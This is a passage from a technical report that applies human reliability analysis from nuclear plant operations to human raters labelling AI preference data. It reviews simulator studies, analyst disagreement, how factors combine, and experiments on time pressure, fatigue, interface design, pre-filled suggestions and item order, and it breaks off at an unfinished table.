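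In one accident scenario, a steam generator tube ruptured and the crews had to identify and isolate the damaged generator. They had little trouble when the instruments worked, but seven of the 14 crews did not manage it when some radiation indicators also failed. One team of analysts had estimated an HEP of 0.02 for this harder version. If that were correct and the crews' errors were independent, seven or more crews would fail less than once in a hundred million repetitions of the experiment. Every crew failed the hardest task, for which another team had estimated an HEP of 0.025.

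Both teams used a simplified version of THERP that lets analysts leave out diagnosis. They assumed that crews who had opened the right emergency procedure would only have to follow it, but the crews had to keep interpreting the state of the plant as they went through the steps. Treating a wrong preference label as a misclick would also leave out diagnosis.

In a second accident the plant lost its supply of water to the steam generators, and in the complicated version two of the three water-level readings were wrong. Crews would have had enough time to respond if they had noticed the problem, but some were so absorbed in the procedure that they did not stop to think about the levels. The researchers judged the misleading readings to be a main cause of poor performance and did not count time as a cause. A rater could similarly work through a checklist conscientiously and still miss a mistake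 because the answer is fluent. Extra time would not help much unless something prompted the rater to look in the right place.

Underestimates on hard tasks were common, but analysts can't correct for them by raising every estimate. The team that predicted an error probability of 0.025 for the task every crew failed also predicted 0.312 for a task that no crew failed. The NRC found no method whose estimates were consistently too high or too low.

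The teams also often ranked the tasks wrongly, particularly in the tube-rupture accident. Some got the order roughly right but gave very easy and very hard tasks HEPs that differed by less than a factor of ten. The teams described the work better than they estimated HEPs, and several correctly identified what would make a task difficult but still calculated a low HEP for it.

The comparison is much less informative for easy tasks. A task with an HEP of 0.05 would produce no failures among 14 crews about half the time, so the experiment could not distinguish that HEP from one of 0.001.

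The experiment also tested the dependence formulas. Most teams used the THERP formula to predict that a crew that started emergency cooling too late to meet one deadline would probably miss the next. Every crew that missed the first deadline met the second, apparently because changes in the plant's condition gave them new information. This supports Whaley and Kelly's view that good new information removes dependence. Most raters get no such information between labels, so the crews' recovery doesn't suggest that raters will correct a persistent misunderstanding.

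A follow-up at an American plant's training simulator gave more encouraging results. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) compared nine teams' predictions with four crews' performance. All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two. Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, and the few mistakes were in the order of the two hardest. Many teams still underestimated the human error probability for the task that every crew failed.

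In this study, the analysts predicted the ranking of tasks better than the absolute error rates. But the tasks varied widely in difficulty, from an uncomplicated tube rupture to a loss of cooling water that every crew failed to handle. The analysts also had advantages over those in the Halden study. They could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors, and some had taken part in the Halden study and learned from it.

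### How far analysts disagree

At least two teams applied each of the main methods in the American study, so the researchers could see how much the results depended on the analyst. For most tasks, teams using the same method estimated human error probabilities (HEPs) within about a factor of ten of each other. SPAR-H was less consistent than the other three methods. All the teams agreed on which task was easiest, but their HEPs for it varied widely, and Liao and colleagues suspect that the field has no agreed error rate for good conditions.

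Earlier results were worse. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave 15 teams the same maintenance and emergency tasks at a German reactor. At first the teams divided up the maintenance tasks so differently that nobody could compare their results. The organisers then specified which errors to analyse, and finally asked every team to estimate the probability of one fully described error, failing to notice that a port on a valve had not closed. The estimates still differed considerably. Some teams looked up the error in different THERP tables, and others used different entries in the same table. The exercise had no measured error rate, so it could not show which estimate was most accurate.

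Much of the disagreement arises because the methods leave analysts to decide how long a task takes, whether to assume people will catch their own mistakes, and which factor a problem belongs under. Laumann and Rasmussen, who interviewed consultants using SPAR-H in the petroleum industry, concluded that its factor definitions overlap too much and need rewriting. More work on the analysis does not necessarily fix this. Liao and colleagues found that detailed task descriptions tended to improve understanding of what would happen but did not always produce better human error probabilities.

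In the online shop example, two analysts could easily disagree about labelling. One might decide that a careful rater needs the full 15 minutes and rate time as barely adequate. Another might think 12 minutes is enough and rate time as nominal. With the other conditions unchanged, the first analyst would get an HEP of 0.50 and the second 0.09. A programme could settle this by timing some raters, which is easier than timing a crew in a reactor accident.

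### Whether factors add or multiply

Multiplying the factors is mostly a convention, which Baweja and colleagues trace to THERP. Some of the developers they interviewed also liked it because it gives higher, more cautious estimates. They were not very worried about precision, since many operator errors have little effect on a plant's overall risk. This reasoning is weaker for labelling, because every wrong label can enter the training data.

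The experimental evidence tends to favour adding the effects of separate factors over multiplying them. Two studies found that ability and conscientiousness each affected job performance, with no sign that one changed the effect of the other. Experiments on combinations such as heat and noise gave somewhat mixed results, but very rarely found a combined effect larger than the sum of the separate ones. Most of this research examined only one or two factors at a time, and job performance is not the same as an error rate. These findings give reason to doubt multiplication, but they do not settle how haste, fatigue and difficulty combine when someone compares two answers.

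Suppose fatigue alone doubles the error rate and haste alone triples it. Together they would make the rate four times as high if their effects add, or six times as high if they multiply. To find out which is true, a labelling programme would need four groups of labels: one made with neither condition, one with fatigue alone, one with haste alone and one with both. The table gives the approximate number of labels needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the effects multiply.

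| Error rate with neither condition | With both, if effects add | With both, if effects multiply | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 23,000 |
| 2% | 8% | 12% | 1,100 |
| 10% | 40% | 60% | 140 |

The first row resembles a simple action in a power plant, and no simulator could run that many trials. A medium-sized labelling project could run enough trials for the other rows. The number of trials needed in practice would be higher than shown, because labels by the same rater are not fully independent. The project would also need test items with known answers.

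### Factors that occur together

The argument for multiplying factors is that they are not independent, which can mean two things. The conditions may be correlated, as when tired raters also tend to be rushed. Their effects may also interact, as when fatigue raises the error rate of rushed raters more than that of unhurried ones. Either can be true without the other, so a correlation between fatigue and haste is not in itself a reason to multiply the two factors.

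Correlation between factors makes it harder to estimate each one's effect from records. Suppose fatigue doubles the error rate, haste triples it, the effects multiply, and rested, unhurried raters get 2% of labels wrong. If tired raters rush 80% of their labels and rested raters rush 20%, tired raters will get 10.4% wrong and rested raters 2.8%. Fatigue will appear to multiply errors by 3.7 instead of 2. An analyst who used 3.7 and then applied a separate multiplier for haste would count part of the effect of haste twice.

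Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, examine this problem for SPAR-H's eight factors. In the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), experts rate each factor, and a weighted sum of the ratings determines the HEP. To deal with the problem, an expert whose ratings on two factors are too highly correlated replaces those factors with a single combined one. A labelling analyst might do the same with tiredness and hours worked.

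Some evidence suggests that factors are connected in practice. *Performance shaping factor dependency assessment* analysed aviation accident reports and found 16 combinations in which one factor acted partly through another, in the way that long shifts might cause labelling errors by making raters tired. It recommends accounting for only the eight combinations in which the indirect effect made up more than 20% of the total. Accident reports are an imperfect source for this because they leave out flights on which crews were tired or badly trained but had no accident.

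In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors for Use in Human Reliability Analysis*, Groth identifies "error contexts", combinations of factors that raise the probability of error by more than the factors would separately. This is evidence against simply adding up the factors' separate effects. But Groth found the combinations using factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups conditions which tend to appear together. That is weaker evidence of an interaction than an experiment that deliberately varied the conditions.

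### The NRC's collection of error data

The NRC has tried to replace expert judgement with data by collecting published results on human error in a database called IDHEAS-DATA. An earlier draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, describes how the staff gathered results from nuclear plants and simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, along with some expert estimates, and sorted them into 27 tables. Twenty tables cover one performance-shaping factor each, including complexity, mental fatigue and time pressure. The other seven cover topics such as the lowest error rates people achieve, the combined effects of several factors, dependence and recovery from errors. Most of these results went into IDHEAS-ECA, so its weights for fatigue and time pressure have a clearer origin than SPAR-H's multiplier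 for degraded fitness.

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025) is the current edition of the database, released in January. A companion volume, the NRC's *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025), followed in July. Verifying the database is useful, but it can't independently test IDHEAS-ECA's predictions, because the method's numbers were set from the same results. An independent test would need new observations like those from Halden, and neither simulator study included IDHEAS-ECA. The NRC has asked Idaho National Laboratory to revisit earlier studies for error data from fully digital control rooms. These data might suit labelling slightly better than data on valves and switches, since raters also work entirely on screens.

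### Tasks closer to labelling

Zimolong's experiment is more like labelling than the reactor studies are. Forty-eight people ran a simulated factory, where they compared graphical indicators, judged how worn the machine tools were and decided when to stop for maintenance. Zimolong varied three conditions to make 12 combinations. Some participants could earn money for good performance, some had a second urgent task, and the amount of information to track was low, medium or high.

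As expected, participants made more errors without the payment, with the second task and with more information. Judges who tried to predict the results thought the second task would matter most, but payment and the amount of information had larger effects. The judges' ranking of the 12 combinations correlated only 0.38 with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

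The methods predicted the overall error rate well but ranked the combinations badly. The measured rate was 0.029, and the estimates were 0.037 from SLIM and 0.016 or 0.024 from THERP, depending on the modifier used. The American simulator study found the reverse, probably because its reactor tasks differed enormously, whereas Zimolong's combinations were versions of one task. A labelling manager usually faces Zimolong's problem, such as whether a shorter session or a simpler screen would help more on the same comparisons.

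The judges had no expertise in HRA, so this was not a fair test of trained analysts. The definition of an error is also debatable. Participants who delayed maintenance could finish more parts, so some of the "errors" were probably gambles. Raters paid by the item have a similar reason to skip a fact check, and an analyst would need to treat that as a choice rather than a lapse of attention.

Essay marking is even closer to preference rating. Boring and colleagues discuss it as a model for testing HRA methods, because markers also lack an objective measure of quality. They list influences on marks that have little to do with what the writer knows, including handwriting, the quality of the other essays and the marker's mood or severity. A rater who has just read five poor answers may well be generous to the sixth, but HRA's lists of factors have no obvious category for the effect of nearby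 items. One study of marking methods compared the marks with the same students' exam results, because agreement between markers could not show who was right.

Labelling programmes can also measure error rates with test items, which gives better numbers than HRA. If raters get 16% of items wrong, a random sample of 100 test items will usually give an estimate between 9% and 23%. That is much more precise than the factor of ten in Kirwan's study, and no analyst has to choose a multiplier. The part of HRA most worth keeping is the earlier work of breaking the task into steps and looking for conditions that cause trouble, because programmes can use it to decide what to vary and where to put test items.

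Calculated human error probabilities could still be useful before a project has any labels, or for errors too rare to count. If reviewers miss a dangerous output once in 10,000 opportunities, it would take about 100,000 test items to observe ten misses. An analyst could produce an estimate in a day or two, but it would be nearly impossible to check. Judging by the Halden crews, it could also be far too low if noticing the danger takes any diagnosis.

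## Experiments on time pressure, task difficulty and fatigue

Several experiments have measured how accurately people label things under time limits. They used relevance judgements, pictures and reading tasks, not preference labels, so applying their results to comparisons of AI answers takes some guesswork.

### Imposed deadlines

In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) had 48 people, nearly all students, judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Everyone worked under limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds per document, in a balanced order. When the time ran out, the text disappeared and they had to decide. Half the documents were relevant, according to earlier judgements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

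| Limit | Accuracy | Average time used | Relevant documents missed | Irrelevant documents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 70% | 9.0 s | 32% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 70% | 12.3 s | 36% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 72% | 17.0 s | 36% | 23% |

The difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the rise in wrongly accepted documents, from 23% to 30%, is almost certainly real. Hurried people called more documents relevant, which made them less accurate on the irrelevant ones and may have made them slightly more accurate on the relevant ones. Measuring only overall accuracy would miss this effect of the deadline.

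SPAR-H would have predicted a much larger effect from the 15-second limit. Under that limit, 31% of labels were wrong, compared with 28% under the 60-second limit, so the odds of an error rose by a factor of about 1.2. If everyone had guessed, half the labels would have been wrong. Given 60 seconds, people spent an average of 21 seconds on a full-length document. An analyst who took that as the time the task needs would rate 15 seconds as inadequate, and SPAR-H would then set the HEP to 1. Even for barely adequate time, SPAR-H's multiplier is 10. People mostly coped by working faster, and they overran the 15-second limit on only 18% of documents.

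*Crowdsourcing relevance assessments* (Maddalena et al., 2016) reports that crowd workers judged relevance better with a time limit than without one, and best with 25 to 30 seconds. Perhaps a deadline keeps people from getting distracted.

Very short time limits cause many more errors. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) asked 30 crowd workers to identify the breed of dog in 250 photographs. Each photograph stayed on screen for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the worker's group, and workers then had unlimited time to answer. Accuracy was 88.3%, 97.8% and 96.0% respectively (counting two similar terriers as one breed). Going from 1 second to 0.1 multiplied the odds of an error by about 6, which is in the region of SPAR-H's multiplier of 10, but a tenth of a second allows barely a glance. Lim and colleagues suggest boredom as a reason for the dip at 2.5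 seconds, since workers couldn't answer until the picture had gone. With ten people in each group, the dip could also be chance.

The errors at 0.1 seconds were fairly easy to remove. When Lim and colleagues sampled three workers and kept only the photographs with a two-thirds majority for one breed, 99.6% of the remaining labels were correct, although this left only 161 of the 250 photographs. Hurried workers seem to have spread their wrong answers across the ten breeds, which isn't possible with most preference labels because they usually have only two options.

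The time raters need depends on the task. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took a median of 47 or 48 seconds to judge a response for helpfulness or harmlessness. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters who compared two 450-word stories on six dimensions took a median of 5.2 minutes. A one-minute limit would be enough for most judgments in the first task but would leave too little time for the second.

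Results from longer reading tasks are mixed. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that raising the limit from 60 to 90 seconds increased accuracy very slightly, even though several people had complained that they couldn't finish reading the arguments. But in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with sufficient time were clearly better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information. Judging information this way is probably the closest of these tasks to the fact-checking part of a preference comparison. Even so, people with sufficient time and no AI assistant averaged only 44% on trustworthiness.

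### The time raters choose to take

Lim and colleagues also looked at an existing dataset in which people had labelled small pictures with no time limit. Of 2,543 people, 2,425 took longer on average over their wrong answers than over their right ones. This is presumably because hard pictures take longer to label and are more often labelled wrongly, not because the extra time causes errors.

Recorded judgement time is a poor guide to quality. *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016) found that workers who judged 30 documents in under 500 seconds all scored below 80%. Among those who took between 500 and 1,800 seconds, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), which studied people linking names in a text to database entries, found lower accuracy among both the fastest and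 the slowest judgements. Slower judgements were better for some names and worse for others.

A fast rater may simply be a good reader. The seven raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had median times ranging from 108 to 418 seconds per pair of stories. The researchers kept the data from one very quick rater, a professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Excluding this rater changed the results about as much as excluding some of the much slower raters.

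### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists have a standard model in which more time can go with either fewer errors or more. In the drift-diffusion model, a rater keeps a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for answer A pushes it up and evidence for B pushes it down, with a lot of random jitter. The rater chooses A when the tally reaches an upper boundary, *a*, and B when it reaches −*a*. The average speed of the tally, called the drift, is *r*, the amount by which A seems better to this rater. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting probability of choosing A and the average decision time *T*:

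$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

If the answers seem equally good, *r* is 0 and the average time is *a*².

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2*ar*, so the gap shrinks if raters hurry and decide with less evidence.

The table shows the formulas' results for two pairs of answers. Answer A is much better in the clear pair (*r* = 2) and slightly better in the close pair (*r* = 0.5). Times are in the model's units.

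| Boundary *a* | Clear pair: errors | Clear pair: time | Close pair: errors | Close pair: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (cautious) | 0.03% | 1.0 | 12% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 | 27% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 (hasty) | 12% | 0.19 | 38% | 0.24 |

A rater facing a deadline can lower the boundary, which makes answers faster but less accurate on both pairs. A rater who keeps the same boundary all day is slower and less accurate on the close pair than on the other, as in untimed records. When a rater judges the same pair repeatedly with the same boundary, response time and choice are independent in the model, so a slow answer is no more likely to be wrong than a quick one.

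If this is roughly how raters decide, no single multiplier for time can be right for every pair. Lowering the boundary from 2 to 1 multiplies the odds of an error by 55 on the clear pair and by 2.7 on the close one. Accuracy still falls by far more percentage points on the close pair, because errors there were already common.

In the model, extra time can also increase errors. Suppose B is worse but reads so well that the evidence drifts toward it (*r* = −0.5). A hasty rater then picks B 62% of the time and a cautious one 88%. More time helps here only if the rater spends it on something that changes the drift, such as checking B's claims.

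It is unclear how well any of this describes someone comparing two 500-word answers. Reading takes time that isn't spent weighing evidence, and Sawarni and colleagues note that this "non-decision time" may depend on the text in language tasks. A rater might also find one decisive flaw in the last paragraph, which doesn't much resemble a steady drift toward one answer.

### Response time as a measure of preference strength

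If nearly everyone picks A, the choices say little about how much better it is. With *a* at 1, raising *r* from 2 to 3 moves A's share of the labels only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but it cuts the average decision time by 31%. If *Y* is 1 for a choice of A and −1 for a choice of B, the two formulas combine into a simple estimate:

$$r = \frac{E[Y]}{E[T]}$$

Sawarni and colleagues used this relationship to train reward models, with a method designed so that small errors in the estimated response times have little effect. It outperformed training on choices alone in a test with pairs of images. However, they generated both the choices and the response times from the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

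Response times could also help when raters disagree. Suppose three-quarters of raters slightly prefer A (*r* = 0.5) and a quarter strongly prefer B (*r* = −2). A gets 55% of the labels, although the average preference slightly favours B. B's supporters decide in about half the time, which reveals how strongly they feel. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and times together can recover the average preference even if each anonymous rater gives only one label. Their real data came from people choosing between sums of money now or later. The main method assumes that all raters have the same boundary, but a rater rushing to finish a shift probably has a lower one. The researchers also point out that standard preference datasets don't record response times.

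The MultiPref dataset contains comparisons of AI answers by 227 crowd workers, along with their response times. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ranked each worker's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trained a reward model to treat the faster ones as stronger preferences. On simulated data, this method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as many labels, but on MultiPref it performed poorly. Using the agreement among four workers instead of their response times raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were misleading because workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and give reasons for it. If they are right, response times could also mislead in the many other labelling projects that ask for ratings or reasons.

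### Difficulty

For preference labels, the best evidence on difficulty concerns pairs that are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements of AI responses after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If errors on the two occasions were independent, this implies that raters departed from their own stable preference 20% of the time on each occasion. Judgements of pairs first rated only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

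Accuracy also depended on the topic in Rahbariasl's experiment, where people correctly judged 83% of documents about railway accidents but only 66% of those about radio waves and brain cancer. The odds of an error were 2.5 times as high on the harder topic, which is between SPAR-H's multipliers for moderate complexity (2) and high complexity (5). Accuracy differed far more between topics than between 15-second and 60-second time limits. This favours IDHEAS-ECA's emphasis on simplifying the task over SPAR-H's emphasis on time, at least for work of this kind.

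Shorter text saved time but did not clearly improve accuracy. Rahbariasl showed people a paragraph-long excerpt for half the documents. With excerpts, they took 10.6 seconds on average instead of 14.9 and got 72% right instead of 70%, a difference in accuracy that could be chance. The effect on accuracy varied widely by topic. Excerpts raised it from 63% to 80% on dogs in law enforcement, but lowered it from 70% to 62% on radio waves and brain cancer. An algorithm had picked the paragraph most likely to be relevant, so the results depend on its choices as much as on length. Shortening an AI answer for a rater could similarly remove the part that contains the flaw.

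The evidence on required expertise is more limited. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Hansen and colleagues in which expertise affected label quality, particularly on difficult tasks.

The dog photographs allow a rough check on whether the effects of difficulty and time pressure on the error rate add or multiply. Across all photographs, cutting the viewing time from 1 second to 0.1 added 9.5 percentage points to the error rate, or multiplied it by 5.4. For dogs that appeared small in the frame, the error rate was 5% at 1 second. Adding predicts a rate of about 15% at 0.1 seconds and multiplying predicts 27%; the measured rate was 31%. For puppies the rate started at 4.8%, so adding predicts 14% and multiplying 26%; the measured rate was 17%. The result for small dogs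 is closer to multiplying, while the result for puppies is closer to adding. The 5% for small dogs also comes from just eight errors, so these results are weak evidence either way.

### Fatigue

Lim and colleagues saw no general decline in accuracy as workers went through the 250 photographs. But they looked at only five people from each group and expected the study to take under 45 minutes, so their result is little evidence about the end of an eight-hour day. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators over several batches and found that they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row while their agreement fell. That looks like fatigue, but nobody varied the workload, so harder or more uniform later batches could also explain it.

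None of these studies randomly assigned raters to long or short sessions, or to breaks. Existing preference data can't easily fill the gap because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, such data usually lack records of time on task, breaks and workload.

A labelling programme could test SPAR-H's fatigue multiplier with a small experiment. If rested raters get 10% of test items wrong, multiplying the odds by 5 would raise the error rate to 36%, and about 40 labels per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. IDHEAS-ECA's weight of 1.15, which applies to understanding after half an hour of demanding attention, would raise the error rate only to 11.5%, and detecting that would take at least 6,700 labels per group. If a small experiment found no difference, that would be strong evidence against SPAR-H's figure but almost none against IDHEAS-ECA's.

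### Slips, mistakes and the order of items

Pandey and colleagues tested whether raters also become less accurate during a session at labelling a category they haven't seen for a while. In the laboratory, three graduate students sorted 800 tweets about a hurricane into four categories, such as damage to infrastructure. The more tweets had passed since a category last appeared, the fewer students labelled it correctly. Long gaps were rare, however, and one student agreed much less with the other two than they did with each other.

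They then gave crowd workers short sequences of tweets in which one category, people affected by the disaster, appeared three times. To provoke slips, they put the first two appearances close together and the third after a long gap. Workers got the first appearance wrong 32% of the time, the second 18% and the third 48%. The odds of an error on the third were 2.8 times as high as the average for the first two (44 responses, p = 0.03). Pandey and colleagues call these errors slips because the workers had supposedly learned the category but failed to bring it to mind. In the terms used for plant operators, they are closer to lapses.

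To study mistakes, they spaced the three appearances evenly and expected errors to fall as workers learned the category. The error rates were 13%, 25% and 18% (38 responses), which shows no such learning. These figures also fit the memory explanation poorly, because the 13% came after eight tweets from other categories, while the 32% in the first experiment came after only three. The comparison is loose because different people did the two experiments, but something besides the length of the gap must have affected the error rate. The experiments also couldn't show whether a worker who chose the wrong label had known the right category, so they couldn't distinguish slips from mistakes.

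Other evidence suggests that item order matters. *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* found that workers who started with mostly irrelevant documents later accepted many irrelevant ones, and that accuracy was highest when the relevant documents came first. HRA has no multiplier for these effects. A programme that asks raters to spot rare safety violations could try Pandey and colleagues' suggestion of showing frequent reminders of each category. They left time pressure and workload to future research.

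### Assigning items by mood and fatigue

If fatigue lowers accuracy, a programme could send its hardest items to its least tired raters. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) designed a system that chooses a rater for each item using information about the item and the rater's past accuracy, mood and fatigue. In tests on five datasets, including handwritten digits and breast cancer diagnoses, the system produced fewer labelling errors than selection that ignored mood and fatigue.

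These tests used simulated raters with simulated fatigue. Mortágua based the raters' moods and energy levels on research into how people vary over the day, then assumed that fatigue worsened performance by 2% in one set of runs and 4% in another. A system that accounts for fatigue should do better in a simulation where fatigue causes errors, so the result doesn't show how much real raters would gain. The assumed penalties are modest by HRA standards. For a rater normally right 90% of the time, they would multiply the error rate by about 1.2 or 1.4, which is close to IDHEAS-ECA's weights for long hours and far below SPAR-H's multiplier of 5.

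In a real programme, the system would also need information on how tired each rater is. Raters paid by the item would have a reason to hide their tiredness if admitting it meant getting less work.

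## Experiments on interface design, answer order and pre-filled labels

A labelling programme can change its rating screen more easily than it can change how tired its raters are. Several experiments have varied only how the same content is presented. Some changes made labels more accurate, while others only changed which labels people chose, often on tasks with no agreed right answer.

### Checking suggested labels

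Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. An AI had supposedly taken the figures from the tables, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors in some. Everyone saw the same ten tables, each with one figure to check. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

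Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule about what counted as a valid answer. The odds of missing an error were about ten times as high for rule errors as for misspellings, on the same screen and with the same instructions. The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, so an HRA analyst would probably have recorded the procedures as available.

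Misunderstanding the rules also led people to reject a correct figure in one table. To recognise that it was correct, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% accepted it. If five such people voted independently, the majority would be wrong about 93% of the time.

Half the participants had to enter the right value for any figure they rejected. They missed more planted errors than the other half but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics.

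Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the extra work makes raters miss 2 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions and reject 7 points fewer of the right ones. Accuracy rises by about 2 points if four in seven suggestions are wrong, and by about 6 if one in ten is. But programmes have people check the suggestions to catch the AI's errors, and in both cases raters miss more of them.

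People spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly, so a manager could not have found errors by looking for quick answers. Neither the three opening figures nor a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made a meaningful difference, although payment had mattered in Zimolong's simulated factory. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. The study didn't assign those attitudes at random, so this doesn't show that making raters more sceptical would help.

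### Pre-filled labels

A screen can also present a suggestion more or less forcefully. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as people's reasons for accepting a vaccine. Some saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's labels listed under the excerpt, and some saw those labels already highlighted among the options.

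Only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had given an excerpt were chosen by all five of its raters when they worked without suggestions, compared with 38% when the labels were highlighted. The share chosen by at least three of the five rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Raters were slower with suggestions, taking 66 seconds per excerpt with highlighted labels and 78 with listed ones, compared with 54 without any. Some of the extra time may have gone on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

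These themes are a matter of interpretation, so the large improvement in agreement can't show whether raters became more accurate or only more alike. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.47 against unassisted raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 in 200 to 19 with the suggestions.

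A programme could measure how much its suggestions change the labels by withholding them on a random sample of items.

### Long answers split into claims

Preference raters often have to compare two long answers and remember what each one contains. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that does part of this work. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims, and another model scores each claim's relevance to the user's question. The interface fades the less relevant claims and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the full text, and according to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they can select a keyword to see the matching claims from both answers.

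In the main test, 160 people judged five pairs of answers on an ordinary screen and five with DxHF. Their choices matched existing preference labels 61.6% of the time on the ordinary screen and 66.3% with DxHF, but they took 18 seconds longer per pair with DxHF. Among raters who were not completely certain, the gain in agreement was 6.4 percentage points.

A gain of 4.7 points is worth more than it sounds, because raters on the ordinary screen were not far above guessing. If raters err independently and every pair is equally hard, the number of labels a majority vote needs to reach a given reliability is roughly proportional to:

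$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

Here *p* is the accuracy of one label. The value falls from 17.6 at 61.6% accuracy to 8.4 at 66.3%, so a programme would need about half as many labels with DxHF. The extra 18 seconds would be worthwhile if an ordinary comparison takes longer than about 17 seconds, which is likely for long answers.

This assumes that the existing crowd workers' labels are correct. If 20% of them were wrong, and those errors were unrelated to the new raters' errors, the true accuracies would be about 69% and 77%, a bigger improvement than the measured one. But if DxHF helped people notice flaws that the crowd workers had missed, the test would count some of those better judgements as errors.

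Shi and colleagues also tried to find out which feature helped. In a test with another 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without the lines and 63% without the fading. Each figure comes from only 108 judgements, so the differences could easily be due to chance. However, participants rated the full version as the most useful.

The test left out conversations that needed professional knowledge, so it gives little evidence about technical comparisons such as the two database answers. Shi and colleagues also say the design is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. Answer B's flaw is the order of its steps, and DxHF lets raters re-sort claims by relevance, which could separate "copy the database" from "keep the shop open". DxHF could also introduce a shared error, because if the models fade the decisive claim, every rater sees it faded.

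### The order of answers and items

Human raters seem to favour the first or second answer only slightly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters chose the second answer more often, by a difference of 5.1%, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time when the order was random.

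An even split between first and second answers doesn't rule out order effects, because some raters could favour the first answer and others the second. A better test is to show raters the same pair in both orders. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, did this for 10% of its comparisons, and raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. Some of the inconsistency comes from ordinary changes of mind, so the effect of order is probably even smaller.

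Order can matter much more for AI judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had to choose one of two summaries reversed their verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model, when the order was swapped.

Randomising answer order is easy and keeps raters' preference for a position from consistently favouring one model's answers. Raters still have the preference, but it adds noise to the comparison between models instead of bias.

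Item order affected relevance judgements and may also affect subjective ratings. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater noticed a text seemed more objective when it followed several highly subjective ones. Each rater saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect could explain some of their disagreement. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. Randomising the order for each rater should again keep such errors from all falling on the same items, though each label is still affected by the ones before it.

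### One screen or several

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the way a programme divides questions between screens matters. They had 917 people judge whether 3,000 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
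|---|---|---|
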